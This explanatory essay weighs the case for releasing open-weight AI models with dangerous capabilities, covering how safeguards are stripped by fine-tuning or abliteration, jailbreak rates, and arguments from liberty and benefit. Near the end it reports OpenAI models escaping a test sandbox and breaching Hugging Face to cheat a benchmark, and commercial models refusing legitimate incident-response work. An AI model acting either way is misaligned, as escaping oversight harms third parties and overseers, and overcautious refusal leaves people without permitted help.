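# Should open-weight AI models be released when their dangerous capabilities cannot be made safe?

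## What open weights are and what "cannot be made safe" means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. Meta has released language models this way since 2023 under the name Llama. Several Chinese companies do the same, including Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.AI (GLM). The practice is contentious because the most capable models can now give real help with cyberattacks, and possibly with biological weapons, while a developer that publishes weights gives up nearly all control over how people use them.

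### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is a long list of numbers and a program that does arithmetic on them. Training adjusts the numbers using an enormous amount of text, until the arithmetic turns a question into a sensible answer. Together the numbers hold whatever the model has learned, though nobody can read a fact off any single one. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*.

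Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model, copy it and pass it on. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples to add or remove some behaviour.

A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Customers of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT send text in and get text back without getting access to the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with all their code and data. A service that lets customers fine-tune a model through the developer's servers still counts as closed on this list, because the weights never leave those servers.

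People often call open-weight models "open source", a software term meaning that anyone may read, change and redistribute a program's source code. Most of these models don't meet that standard. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires all the necessary code, data and parameters, and most developers keep their training data secret. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, classes Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as open-weight and reserves "open source" for a smaller set, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2, with Nvidia's Nemotron models somewhere in between. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the Open Source Initiative's definition "terrible" because it allows secret training data, which he considers the true source code of a neural network (Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry Is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*).

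Without the training data, an outsider cannot rebuild the model. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) compares a trained model to a cake, which nobody can take apart to recover the exact ingredients and baking instructions. This matters a great deal to a company hoping to make a rival to Llama, but very little to someone who wants to use Llama to cause harm, because running and fine-tuning a model require only the weights.

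Many open-weight models have licences that forbid certain uses, but these licences do not reliably prevent misuse. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that developers can enforce them, and cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

Hardware is a more serious obstacle. The largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and some expertise to run, and even more to retrain. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes weights itself), Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect misuse of the strongest models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. But they also point out that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download.

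### Where the safeguards sit

Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use. Some are inside the model and others are outside it, and publishing the weights affects the two kinds differently.

The safeguard inside the model is its trained refusal. A model gets most of its core knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it processes trillions of fragments of text. The developer then trains it on how to behave, which includes declining certain requests. So a model that declines to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen has not necessarily lost the information. The later training taught it to refuse requests that look harmful, but the knowledge is still in the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it.

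A model's habit of refusing harmful requests is easier to change. Training created it, so more training can erode it. This sometimes happens by accident, and Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. More often it is deliberate. Casper and colleagues describe thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

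The other safeguards sit outside the model, in separate programs and office procedures that the developer runs. Filters screen the questions and answers, logs record who asked for what, and staff check the identity of some customers and close the accounts of others. These safeguards work because every request passes through the developer's servers. When the model runs on someone else's machine, the developer doesn't receive the requests, so it can't filter or log them, and it has no user accounts to close. It can publish a filter alongside the weights, and some users will welcome it, but the person running the model decides whether to switch it on.

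### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that a dangerous model "cannot be made safe" can mean one or more of three things: users can remove its safeguards, nobody can separate its dangerous ability from its useful ones, or nobody can undo its release. Each claim needs different evidence, and at least one also applies to closed models.

The safeguards on today's open-weight models can be removed. Casper and colleagues go further and argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make removal onerous. A safeguard's value then depends on how hard it is to remove. One that a hobbyist can strip in an afternoon is worth little, while one that takes a well-funded laboratory months to strip might be worth a lot. Researchers are still testing how difficult they can make removal.

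Closed models have a similar weakness. A jailbreak is a request worded to get past a model's safeguards, and it needs no access to the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and more than a hundred other contributors, cites a large competition that produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 commercial AI systems. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarises tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got through about half the time. Safeguards also fail outside tests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. Nvidia, the chipmaker, therefore has a point when it replies to critics that such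 risks "are not unique to open systems", quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

Someone who jailbreaks a closed model does it through an account on servers the developer may be monitoring, and the method may stop working once the developer notices. By contrast, a copy of an open-weight model that has been stripped of its safeguards keeps working, and no developer sees it in use.

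The claim that danger and usefulness cannot be separated is about knowledge, so it applies equally to closed models. Security engineers and attackers both need to find a program's flaws, whether to repair or exploit them. Some laboratory procedures serve both harmless and harmful experiments. People can also split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, unlearning methods, which suppress a whole area of knowledge, make models safer but also prevent some good uses, and the suppression has been hard to make robust.

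The claim that dangerous and useful capabilities are inseparable probably holds better for hacking than for some parts of biology. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which developers sharply reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks by leaving the relevant texts out of pretraining, though one such attempt, on an OpenAI model, did not work. They leave open whether this approach can help in cybersecurity, where knowledge of attack and defense is closely entangled.

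A closed developer can't separate the useful abilities from the dangerous ones either, but it can control who uses them. For example, it can offer its best model for finding security flaws only to vetted security teams. A developer that allows unrestricted downloads can't do this, because everyone gets the same model.

Open release is also permanent, because a developer cannot recall copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. This is the sharpest difference between open and closed models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, for which Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could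 only have published a better one and asked people to switch.

Taking a model down from Hugging Face or GitHub, the sites where most people look for such files, puts off many casual users. It does not remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere, and a determined person will find one. Tse and colleagues describe releasing weights as a one-way door, because a developer can always release a closed model later but can never withdraw it once it is open. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bases much of his scepticism about the strongest open-weight models on the same point, that nobody can revoke or update published weights.

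The nearest equivalent to open release for a closed model is theft of its weights. Stolen weights are as irretrievable as published ones, and they would probably come from a stronger model and be taken by someone with no reputation to protect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Keeping weights closed therefore makes a leak less likely but cannot guarantee against one.

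The phrase "cannot be made safe" fully applies only when all three claims are true of the same model. If safeguards lasted, the permanence of a release would be much less of a worry. If a developer could cleanly remove the dangerous ability, there would be nothing left to safeguard. If a release could be undone, the harm from a mistake would stop after some weeks. "Cannot" also means "cannot with the methods known on the day of release", but the published copy lasts indefinitely, and people will be able to try every technique invented later on it.

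### Four terms

Misuse is harm that a person uses a model to cause. One form is already common. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Loss of control is harm from a model's own actions that no person intended or can stop. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. This happened during OpenAI's own testing, so it is weak evidence about published weights. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that openness aggravates because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that openness makes it worse. The worry that nobody can switch off every copy of a misbehaving open-weight model is inferred from the permanence of a release, and no one has yet observed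 that harm.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. A new open-weight model that writes convincing scam emails adds almost no marginal risk if a dozen free models already write them equally well, even though the emails are harmful. If the model can break into bank networks that no available tool can breach, its marginal risk is large.

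The offence–defence balance concerns whether a capability that everyone holds helps attackers or defenders more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that new AI models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Whether finding these flaws makes the world safer depends on whether defenders fix them before attackers exploit them, which in turn depends on things such as how quickly a hospital installs its updates.

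### The choice, and who makes it

The question is whether a developer should publish the weights of a finished model with a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could materially help someone cause mass harm, mainly through cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The question concerns finished models, whose developers can no longer leave dangerous texts out of the pretraining data without starting again. It also concerns only models with dangerous capabilities, which excludes the great majority of the more than 200,000 text-generating models that Özcan and colleagues counted on Hugging Face in mid-2025. A developer can also widen access in steps, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, and publish the weights last or never.

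Whether a state should forbid publication is a separate question from whether a developer should publish, though public argument tends to confuse them. In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a statement supporting open AI, signed by 77 organisations. Anthropic was not among them and was soon cast as the enemy of open models. Amodei answered that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as Fierce Network reported. A company can keep its own weights closed, and think others unwise to publish theirs, without wanting a law against it. Someone else might defend a developer's legal right to publish and still think it wrong to do so in a given case.

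A ban needs further justification, because it binds developers who disagree. Someone has to decide which models are too dangerous, and someone has to enforce that decision against companies in other countries. Once the weights are out, governments, like companies, can no longer act on the file itself, only on things around it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still do some good there if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

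## The case for release from individual liberty and "free will"

People who defend open weights in the name of freedom use four arguments, often mixing them in one essay. The free-will argument is that whoever misuses a model is to blame, and its maker should leave people the choice. The ownership argument is that people should control the software on their own computers. The privacy argument concerns dissidents and others whose requests to a chatbot could get them arrested. The power argument is against a society in which everyone needs a few companies' permission to use its most important technology.

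The arguments from individual liberty and free will support different conclusions. The liberty argument supports giving a dissident a model that works offline, but she doesn't need one that can hack into a bank. The free will argument holds that toolmakers are never to blame for misuse, so it applies to a model regardless of its hacking ability.

### Free will and blame

People usually make the free-will argument in passing, and it has no standard version. The version below is a reconstruction that no author has put forward in this form. It resembles an old explanation of why a good God would allow evil, which holds that people who could not choose wrongly would not really be choosing.

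1. A model harms nobody until a person chooses to use it harmfully.
2. The person who makes that choice does the wrong. The maker of a general-purpose tool does not share the blame merely because someone misused it.
3. A maker can rule out every harmful use only by deciding in advance what everyone may do with the model, including people who would never have misused it.
4. Choosing well is worth something only if the person could have chosen badly, so a maker who decides for people takes something valuable from them.
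5. The maker may therefore release the model, and should leave users both the choice and the blame.

Premises 1 and 2 are common among people who build open models. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Howard (2023) points out that a model takes in numbers and returns numbers, and does nothing in the world until someone connects it to something. He writes that anyone may build a computer or make paper without having to ensure that people use it only for good. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a free program that strips the refusals from open-weight models, likewise told NPR that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools" (Michigan Public, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, 2026). In *Open Source AI Ethics*, the open-model developer Nous Research makes the same point with the example of a hammer, which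 can be used to build a house or kill someone.

*Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?*, an essay from the Biden years, argues that governments should punish illicit uses of AI rather than restrict the models. It also suggests that models may be protected speech. On this view, companies may put reasonable limits on their own products, but the law determines which conduct is acceptable for everyone else.

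Premises 3 and 4 are rarer in print. The closest match is *The Summer the Machines Stopped Saying No*, a 2026 essay by the inventor of Luci, an inflatable solar lantern. He writes, "The chosen restraint is character. Imposed restraint is policy." More than five million Lucis have been distributed, many of them to refugee camps and disaster zones, and he assumes that some have lit things he would rather not know about. He accepted that from the start, because the alternative was a lamp that questioned its owner before switching on. He thinks a model trained to refuse does question its users, and does it badly, because it can't see who is asking and gives a midwife and a poisoner the same lecture.

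He is uneasy about the implications. Removing a company's judgement does not put another in its place, and he admits that words were never as innocent as light. He also accepts at least one exception to premise 4, since he does not object to a machine refusing to guide a stranger through making a nerve agent. His argument is still the nearest thing to a published defence of that premise.

Premise 2 is also narrower than it looks. Howard would hold a toolmaker liable for negligence, or for contributing directly to the harm. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, goes further. He founded Drupal, an open-source system for building websites. He doesn't think the project is responsible when someone uses its code to run a fraudulent site, but he does think it is responsible for how it handles security flaws, because it controls that. By the same reasoning, users are responsible for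 deliberately misusing a model, while its developer is responsible for the training, the testing and the decision to release it.

Two people can be responsible for the same harm. The free-will argument shows that the user is guilty, which hardly anyone denies, but the developer may be guilty too unless releasing the model was reasonable.

### Ownership

The ownership argument starts from the computer on the desk.

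1. People are entitled to decide what their own tools do, within the law.
2. A model running on my computer is my tool.
3. A trained refusal lets the model's maker overrule me inside something I own.
4. I may therefore remove the refusal, and other people may help me do it.
5. Only a model with published weights can become mine in this way. A closed model remains the company's, and I use it on the company's terms.
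6. A developer who publishes weights therefore gives people a freedom that no closed service can offer.

Eric Hartford, who trains models not to refuse requests, wrote in *Uncensored Models* (2023), "It's my computer, it should do what I want." His toaster toasts when he wants and his knife cuts what he wants, he reasoned, so he did not see why a model on his own machine should argue with him.

Hartford objected that many open models of the time had been trained to answer questions using text that ChatGPT produced, and had picked up its refusals along with its answers. People running a model at home, with no connection to OpenAI, were therefore subject to OpenAI's judgement of what was fit to discuss, which Hartford thought reflected American popular culture and liberal politics. He wanted Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans each to have a model of their own, and argued for starting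 from a model with no refusals and letting people add the values they wanted. He did agree that a public chatbot on the web should resist questions about making bombs.

Models sometimes refuse legitimate requests, and they have continued to do so since 2023. Hartford's example was a novelist whose villains commit murder. *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* adds a historian whose archive is full of racist language, and notes that early versions of ChatGPT would write an essay praising *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion ruling, but not one praising the decision that overturned it. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that many customers complained that Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, refused harmless requests that touched on biology or cybersecurity.

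Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, has built a business around these complaints. At the end of August 2026 it launched a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 with many of the usual safeguards removed, and it advertises AI that "doesn't say no". It offers the model for offensive cyber work and for testing other systems' defences, which other models often refuse to do. Yet a spokesperson told Wright that the company's models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. Most people will welcome those restrictions, but Hartford's principle, taken strictly, counts against them as much as it does against OpenAI's.

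Demand for such models is large. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public. People make these models by editing the weights to remove refusals. According to *The Summer the Machines Stopped Saying No*, Weidmann told the *Financial Times* that people had used Heretic to make over 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total. Nobody knows what most of the downloaders do with them. Known uses include security research and pornography, and one person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives.

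The argument has a gap between steps 4 and 6. My right to do as I like with my toaster doesn't oblige anyone to sell me one. Ownership is a good reason to leave people alone once they have the weights, but a much weaker reason for a developer to release the weights. The link between the two is the idea that owning an AI will matter a great deal. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is officially neutral on the dispute but presents this idea sympathetically. It says that if AI becomes central to life, open weights could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". A toaster that refuses to toast is only a nuisance, but an AI that refuses could matter much more to someone who needs it to earn a living.

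### Privacy and dissent

Gladstein has spent two years working with the Human Rights Foundation to help activists use AI. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), he asks readers to imagine a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who needs an AI's help to plan a protest before morning. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude, her plan passes through a company's servers.

1. People who oppose their governments need AI, because they have little money and few staff, and because those governments already use AI against them.
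2. A request to a closed model reaches the company that runs it. The company can read it, a government can demand it, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal it.
3. A model on the dissident's own computer sends her requests to nobody.
4. Only published weights let her run a model that way.
5. Without open-weight models, then, she must either go without AI or risk exposure.

Premise 2 can hold even if the company isn't malicious. Gladstein observes that AI companies comply with some government requests in order to stay in business, and that OpenAI's transparency reports describe this. He adds a second barrier, unrelated to secrecy. Closed models generally require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, and billions of people don't have one.

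His evidence for premise 1 comes from people he has worked with. The foundation has equipped dozens of well-known activists with AI assistants, including Srdja Popovic of Serbia and Leopoldo López of Venezuela. Activists have used AI to build online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when a government cuts off the internet. This first-hand testimony from a committed advocate is good evidence that the tools are useful, but it doesn't measure how much they have affected anyone's safety.

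Some of the argument assumes more capable local AI than is now available. Gladstein himself says local AI is in its early stages, and that the models that fit on a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. The lantern inventor is more optimistic, and thinks a used laptop costing about $400 can now handle most everyday work. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, also runs on a personal computer, according to Fortune (2026). But a model the size of Kimi K3 is far too large for any laptop, so a dissident who wanted to use it would have to rent a server and trust its owner, though she could choose an owner outside her government's reach.

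If small models are good enough for her work, she gains little from the release of very large ones, which are the most likely to be dangerous. If they aren't, she doesn't yet have the privacy that Gladstein wants for her.

Running a model locally also protects only the requests, so police who seize the laptop can read whatever is on it. A government that blocks websites can block Hugging Face, although Gladstein writes that nobody can stop a person from downloading a model from a site like it. People can still share the file on a memory stick, as they do with banned books and films.

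A closed service might one day offer something similar. In the August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promises a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information or give anyone else access to it. That would weaken premise 2 considerably. But Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) noted that Meta's existing policies let it train its AI on nearly every interaction with its service, apart from a recently added incognito mode. A dissident would have to trust the company's promise and hope that no government later forced the company to break it, whereas she can use a local model on a computer disconnected from the internet.

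### Power and permission

The power argument for releasing open-weight models rests on an old idea of freedom that political philosophers call republican. On this view, a servant whose master never interferes is still not free, because the master could start interfering tomorrow and the servant knows it.

1. People who can do something only while someone else permits it are not free to do it, even if permission always comes.
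2. Customers of a closed model are in this position. The company can change the model, restrict it or close their accounts.
3. The more people rely on AI to work, learn and defend themselves, the more of their lives depends on that permission.
4. Those who hold the full model can do far more with it than those who use a restricted service, and the gap grows as they use AI to build better AI.
5. If AI becomes very powerful, a few companies, and any government that controls them, will hold power that nobody else can check.
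6. Published weights end the dependence, because nobody can take them back.

The sixth premise relies on the fact that a company can't withdraw a model after releasing its weights. This permanence worries Amodei and other sceptics of open release, and people concerned about misuse see it as the main danger. For those concerned about domination, it is the main attraction, because the company can't threaten to take the model away.

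Howard gave the fullest account of the later premises. He was responding to a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and suggested that developers might need licences. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. Howard conceded that no one can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as no one can build a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. He inferred that the only way to prevent misuse is to stop people from using the model directly and give them a narrow service instead.

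Howard argues that people with the full model can fine-tune it, study its insides and use it to build the next one, so anyone who wants money or power will try to get it too. Rich companies and governments can train their own models, which then cost about $100 million each. Others can bribe, blackmail or hack their way to a copy, since the model is only a file. Ambitious people can take jobs in the companies and government offices that control access. Howard concludes that the technology will belong to the very rich and to people willing to steal it, while the law-abiding public is left with the narrow service. He expects this to lead to violence, which he thinks is how societies have usually undone such large differences in power.

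Howard instead favors what he sees as the Enlightenment's bet on extending education and the vote beyond an elite, which he says made societies safer and better. He contrasts this with a line from Joseph de Maistre, a French opponent of the Enlightenment, who held that man left to himself "is too wicked to be free".

Before the 2024 US election, Nous Research raised the same fear by asking left-leaning readers how they would feel about Donald Trump controlling powerful AI, and right-leaning readers how they would feel about Kamala Harris deciding what counted as misinformation. A person who trusts today's government to control powerful AI is also trusting the next one. In the NPR story that Michigan Public carried, Weidmann said that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structure forever".

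Part of Howard's essay now looks dated. He told regulators they had time to wait, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. Three years later, Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability, within the next few years. But the argument about power doesn't depend on the slow forecast, and if anything is more urgent without it.

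Howard was also arguing against laws that would bind every developer. One company withholding one model does not create the world he fears as long as others publish comparable ones. His argument applies to an individual developer only indirectly, because if every developer held back for the same good reasons, the result would be much the same as a ban.

### Zuckerberg's version

Zuckerberg is the most prominent person making this kind of argument in 2026. In one week in July, he published an open letter and a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed and gave an interview to the *New York Times*, as The News International's *Zuckerberg's AI media blitz* (2026) recounts. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) quotes the op-ed's central question of who will have access to superintelligence.

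In the interview, Zuckerberg complained that other AI companies talk of little but doom, and said it was "literally impossible to have a single benevolent superintelligence" aligned with everyone at once (Knapp, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*). He argues at length in *The Future is for Everyone* that people's values conflict, so any single system has to favour some of them over others, and no technical advance will change that. He would rather give everyone a superintelligence of their own and let them check one another. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were in the wrong, but he thinks trials would be fairer than they are now if everybody had one.

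Zuckerberg also borrows from the ownership argument. To him, aligning an AI means giving it its user's goals instead of its maker's, within legal and safety limits. He mentions a leading model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised tests are unethical. Hartford made much the same complaint in 2023.

But giving everyone access is different from giving everyone the weights. Most people would get Zuckerberg's superintelligence as a free or paid service from Meta. They would have a capable assistant but would still depend on Meta's permission to use it. Howard's argument applies to that arrangement as much as to OpenAI's.

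Meta's record on open releases is mixed. It released its Llama models openly for years, then hired a new team and gave priority to closed models that it could charge for (The Star, *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, 2026). In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company needed to be careful about what it open-sourced, citing risks from superintelligence (Nolan, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, 2025). In August 2026 Meta returned to open releases with Muse Glimmer and promised a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2, while giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for every release. Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on open models, including foreign ones, but promises only that Meta will publish some of its own.

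### When the model is dangerous

All four arguments support releasing a harmless model, but few people oppose that. Buytaert notes that even Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The difficult case is a model that could give someone real help in causing mass harm.

The ownership argument depends most on the model being fairly safe. Hartford compares his model to a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife, all of which ordinary adults may legally own. My right to control my property doesn't settle what I may own, so the argument also needs the premise that private people may own a dangerous model. Hartford partly defends this premise by arguing that knowledge is not illegal and that wanting to know how someone builds a bomb is very different from building one. That defence fits a model that explains things better than one that carries out the attack itself,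 and offensive hacking is one of the jobs Abliteration advertises.

Gladstein's argument doesn't depend on the model being harmless, but it gives no reason to prefer a dangerous model to a safer one. If two open-weight models are equally useful for planning protests and one contains much less information about pathogens, a dissident loses nothing by using the safer one. She has a reason to want the dangerous model only where its useful abilities can't be separated from its harmful ones. That may well be the case in computer security, since activists who need to protect their communications need some of the skills that attackers use.

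In its pure form, the free-will argument applies no matter how dangerous the model is, because a murderer is just as guilty whether the weapon was easy or hard to get. It covers only misuse, since premise 1 leaves out any harm that a model might do without a person choosing it. The people who come closest to holding this argument tend to add a second claim, which would be unnecessary if the neutrality of tools were enough. Nous Research, for example, says that tools are neutral and adds that search engines and books already contain the same information about weapons. That addition is a claim about marginal risk, so it could be true of one model and false of the next.

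Buytaert is more explicit. He would allow publication by default, but would accept a government block on clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By catastrophic harm he means mass casualties or something comparable, not ordinary fraud and abuse. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, but he believed one eventually would.

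Only the power argument gets stronger as models become more dangerous. Howard considers two futures. In one, AI levels off as a significant but manageable technology, and strict rules do little harm beyond protecting a few incumbents. In the other, the dangerous case that concerns him, AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, and letting a few organisations keep it is the worst outcome.

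If he can't claim that the models are harmless, he needs the premise that people are safer when everyone has such a capability than when only a few do. Howard believes this because he thinks most people are not "Bad Guys" and many of them will use the models to protect others. Zuckerberg believes it firmly about cybersecurity but more cautiously about biology, where he says there are few precedents. In his August essay, he accepts that Meta should change its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. That plan is workable for a service that Meta runs, but once Meta has published a model's weights, it could apply the change only to its next model.

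## The case that release does more good than harm

A developer should publish a dangerous model if the good outweighs the harm, whether or not anyone has a right to it. Some people will do harm with the weights, but others will use them to prevent harm, and many more will get cheaper and more useful software.

Weighing the harms and benefits of a release means counting only those that the release adds. The added harm is the marginal risk. Likewise, a benefit that people could have had from a closed service isn't a benefit of release, though defenders of open weights mention this less often than they mention marginal risk.

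The argument acquired its most prominent statement and its favourite example within eight days of each other, in July 2026.

### The July letter

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in the middle of that month and said it rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors were alarmed, and policymakers in Washington began to discuss cracking down on Chinese AI, according to Shepard (2026) in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. A week later, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter that Jensen Huang shared in his first post on X.

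Most of the letter is about the economy. Start-ups, hospitals and factories could build on strong models without training their own or paying top prices for every task, and competition among suppliers would keep prices down. The letter contains no figures for these benefits. Figures are hardly needed for a harmless model, since there is little harm to outweigh, but the size of the benefit matters a lot when the model is dangerous.

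The signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of a model on release and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still argue, on security as well as economic grounds, that a ban is the wrong response.

The signers say attackers already use advanced AI, so the people protecting networks need models with "comparable capabilities" to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. This is plausible for computer security, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it with the same tool. The signers don't mention biological weapons. If a hospital had the same model as a bioterrorist, it would still have to wait for someone to make a vaccine.

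The signers also expect openness to make models safer, because many outside researchers can examine them, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They compare this with open-source software, where they think transparency has proved more secure than secrecy. The comparison only partly holds, because fixes spread differently. When someone finds a security hole in a web server, the maintainers release a corrected version, and most people who run the server want it. A person who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to switch to a safer one. Developers can still use outside research to improve the next model, and users can learn from it about the risks of the current one.

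Their remaining security claim is that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", since a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They are right about reliability. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, recalls that the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers who had another capable model available were better off. Having more independent suppliers makes an outage less serious, but it also increases the risk of misuse, because an attacker needs only the least guarded model.

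The signers ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". A company could agree with all of this and still keep its own best model closed, as do OpenAI and Google, which both signed later.

### Who signed

The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had 25 signers on the first day. By 3 August, the list on Microsoft's copy had more than 270 names.

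Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* sorts the original signers into chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software and security firms, and venture funds. The model developers, such as Meta and Mistral, had all already published weights. Shepard notes that open models could spread the use of AI and so increase Nvidia's chip sales. Many of the other signers adapt or build on models that others paid to train, and they save money as free models improve.

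The letter also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this the only surprising part of the letter. The timing helps explain why it was included. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that a few days earlier Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had said the government would look into accusations that Chinese developers were distilling American models, and might consider sanctions.

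Companies on the other side have interests too. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the three biggest companies that had not signed on the first day were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which lead in closed models and would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI signed later, but its signature is hard to interpret because, according to Platformer, it has reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models. Anthropic never signed, and Amodei replied three days later with a warning about cyber and biological attacks.

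This makes the letter's 270 signatures weaker evidence than they look, but it doesn't make the letter wrong. The opinions of the security companies that signed, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, deserve more weight than a food delivery firm's, even though they also have products to sell. One signer, Hugging Face, had just been through the situation the letter describes.

### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

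In early July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which a model must write working attack code for a known software flaw. OpenAI reduced the models' usual refusals to see the most they could do. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the one program that connected the test environment to the internet, and used it to get out. They inferred that Hugging Face probably stored the answers to the test, and on 11 July they broke in to look for them.

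The models got in through a dataset rigged to run commands on Hugging Face's servers when the site processed it. They then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They eventually reached the database that held the answers. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July without knowing whose models they were, and OpenAI didn't identify them publicly until 21 July.

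The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate suspicious signals from routine ones, had detected the intrusion. The security team then needed to work out from a log of more than 17,000 actions what the intruder had done and in what order, which credentials it had touched, and which actions were decoys.

The team first gave this work to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because analysing the log meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the company's technical timeline later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

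So the team ran GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released in June, on its own machines. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face says it would usually take days. Because the model ran in-house, neither the attacker's data nor the credentials left the company. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Delangue's business depends on open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before, but nobody has disputed his company's account of the refusals.

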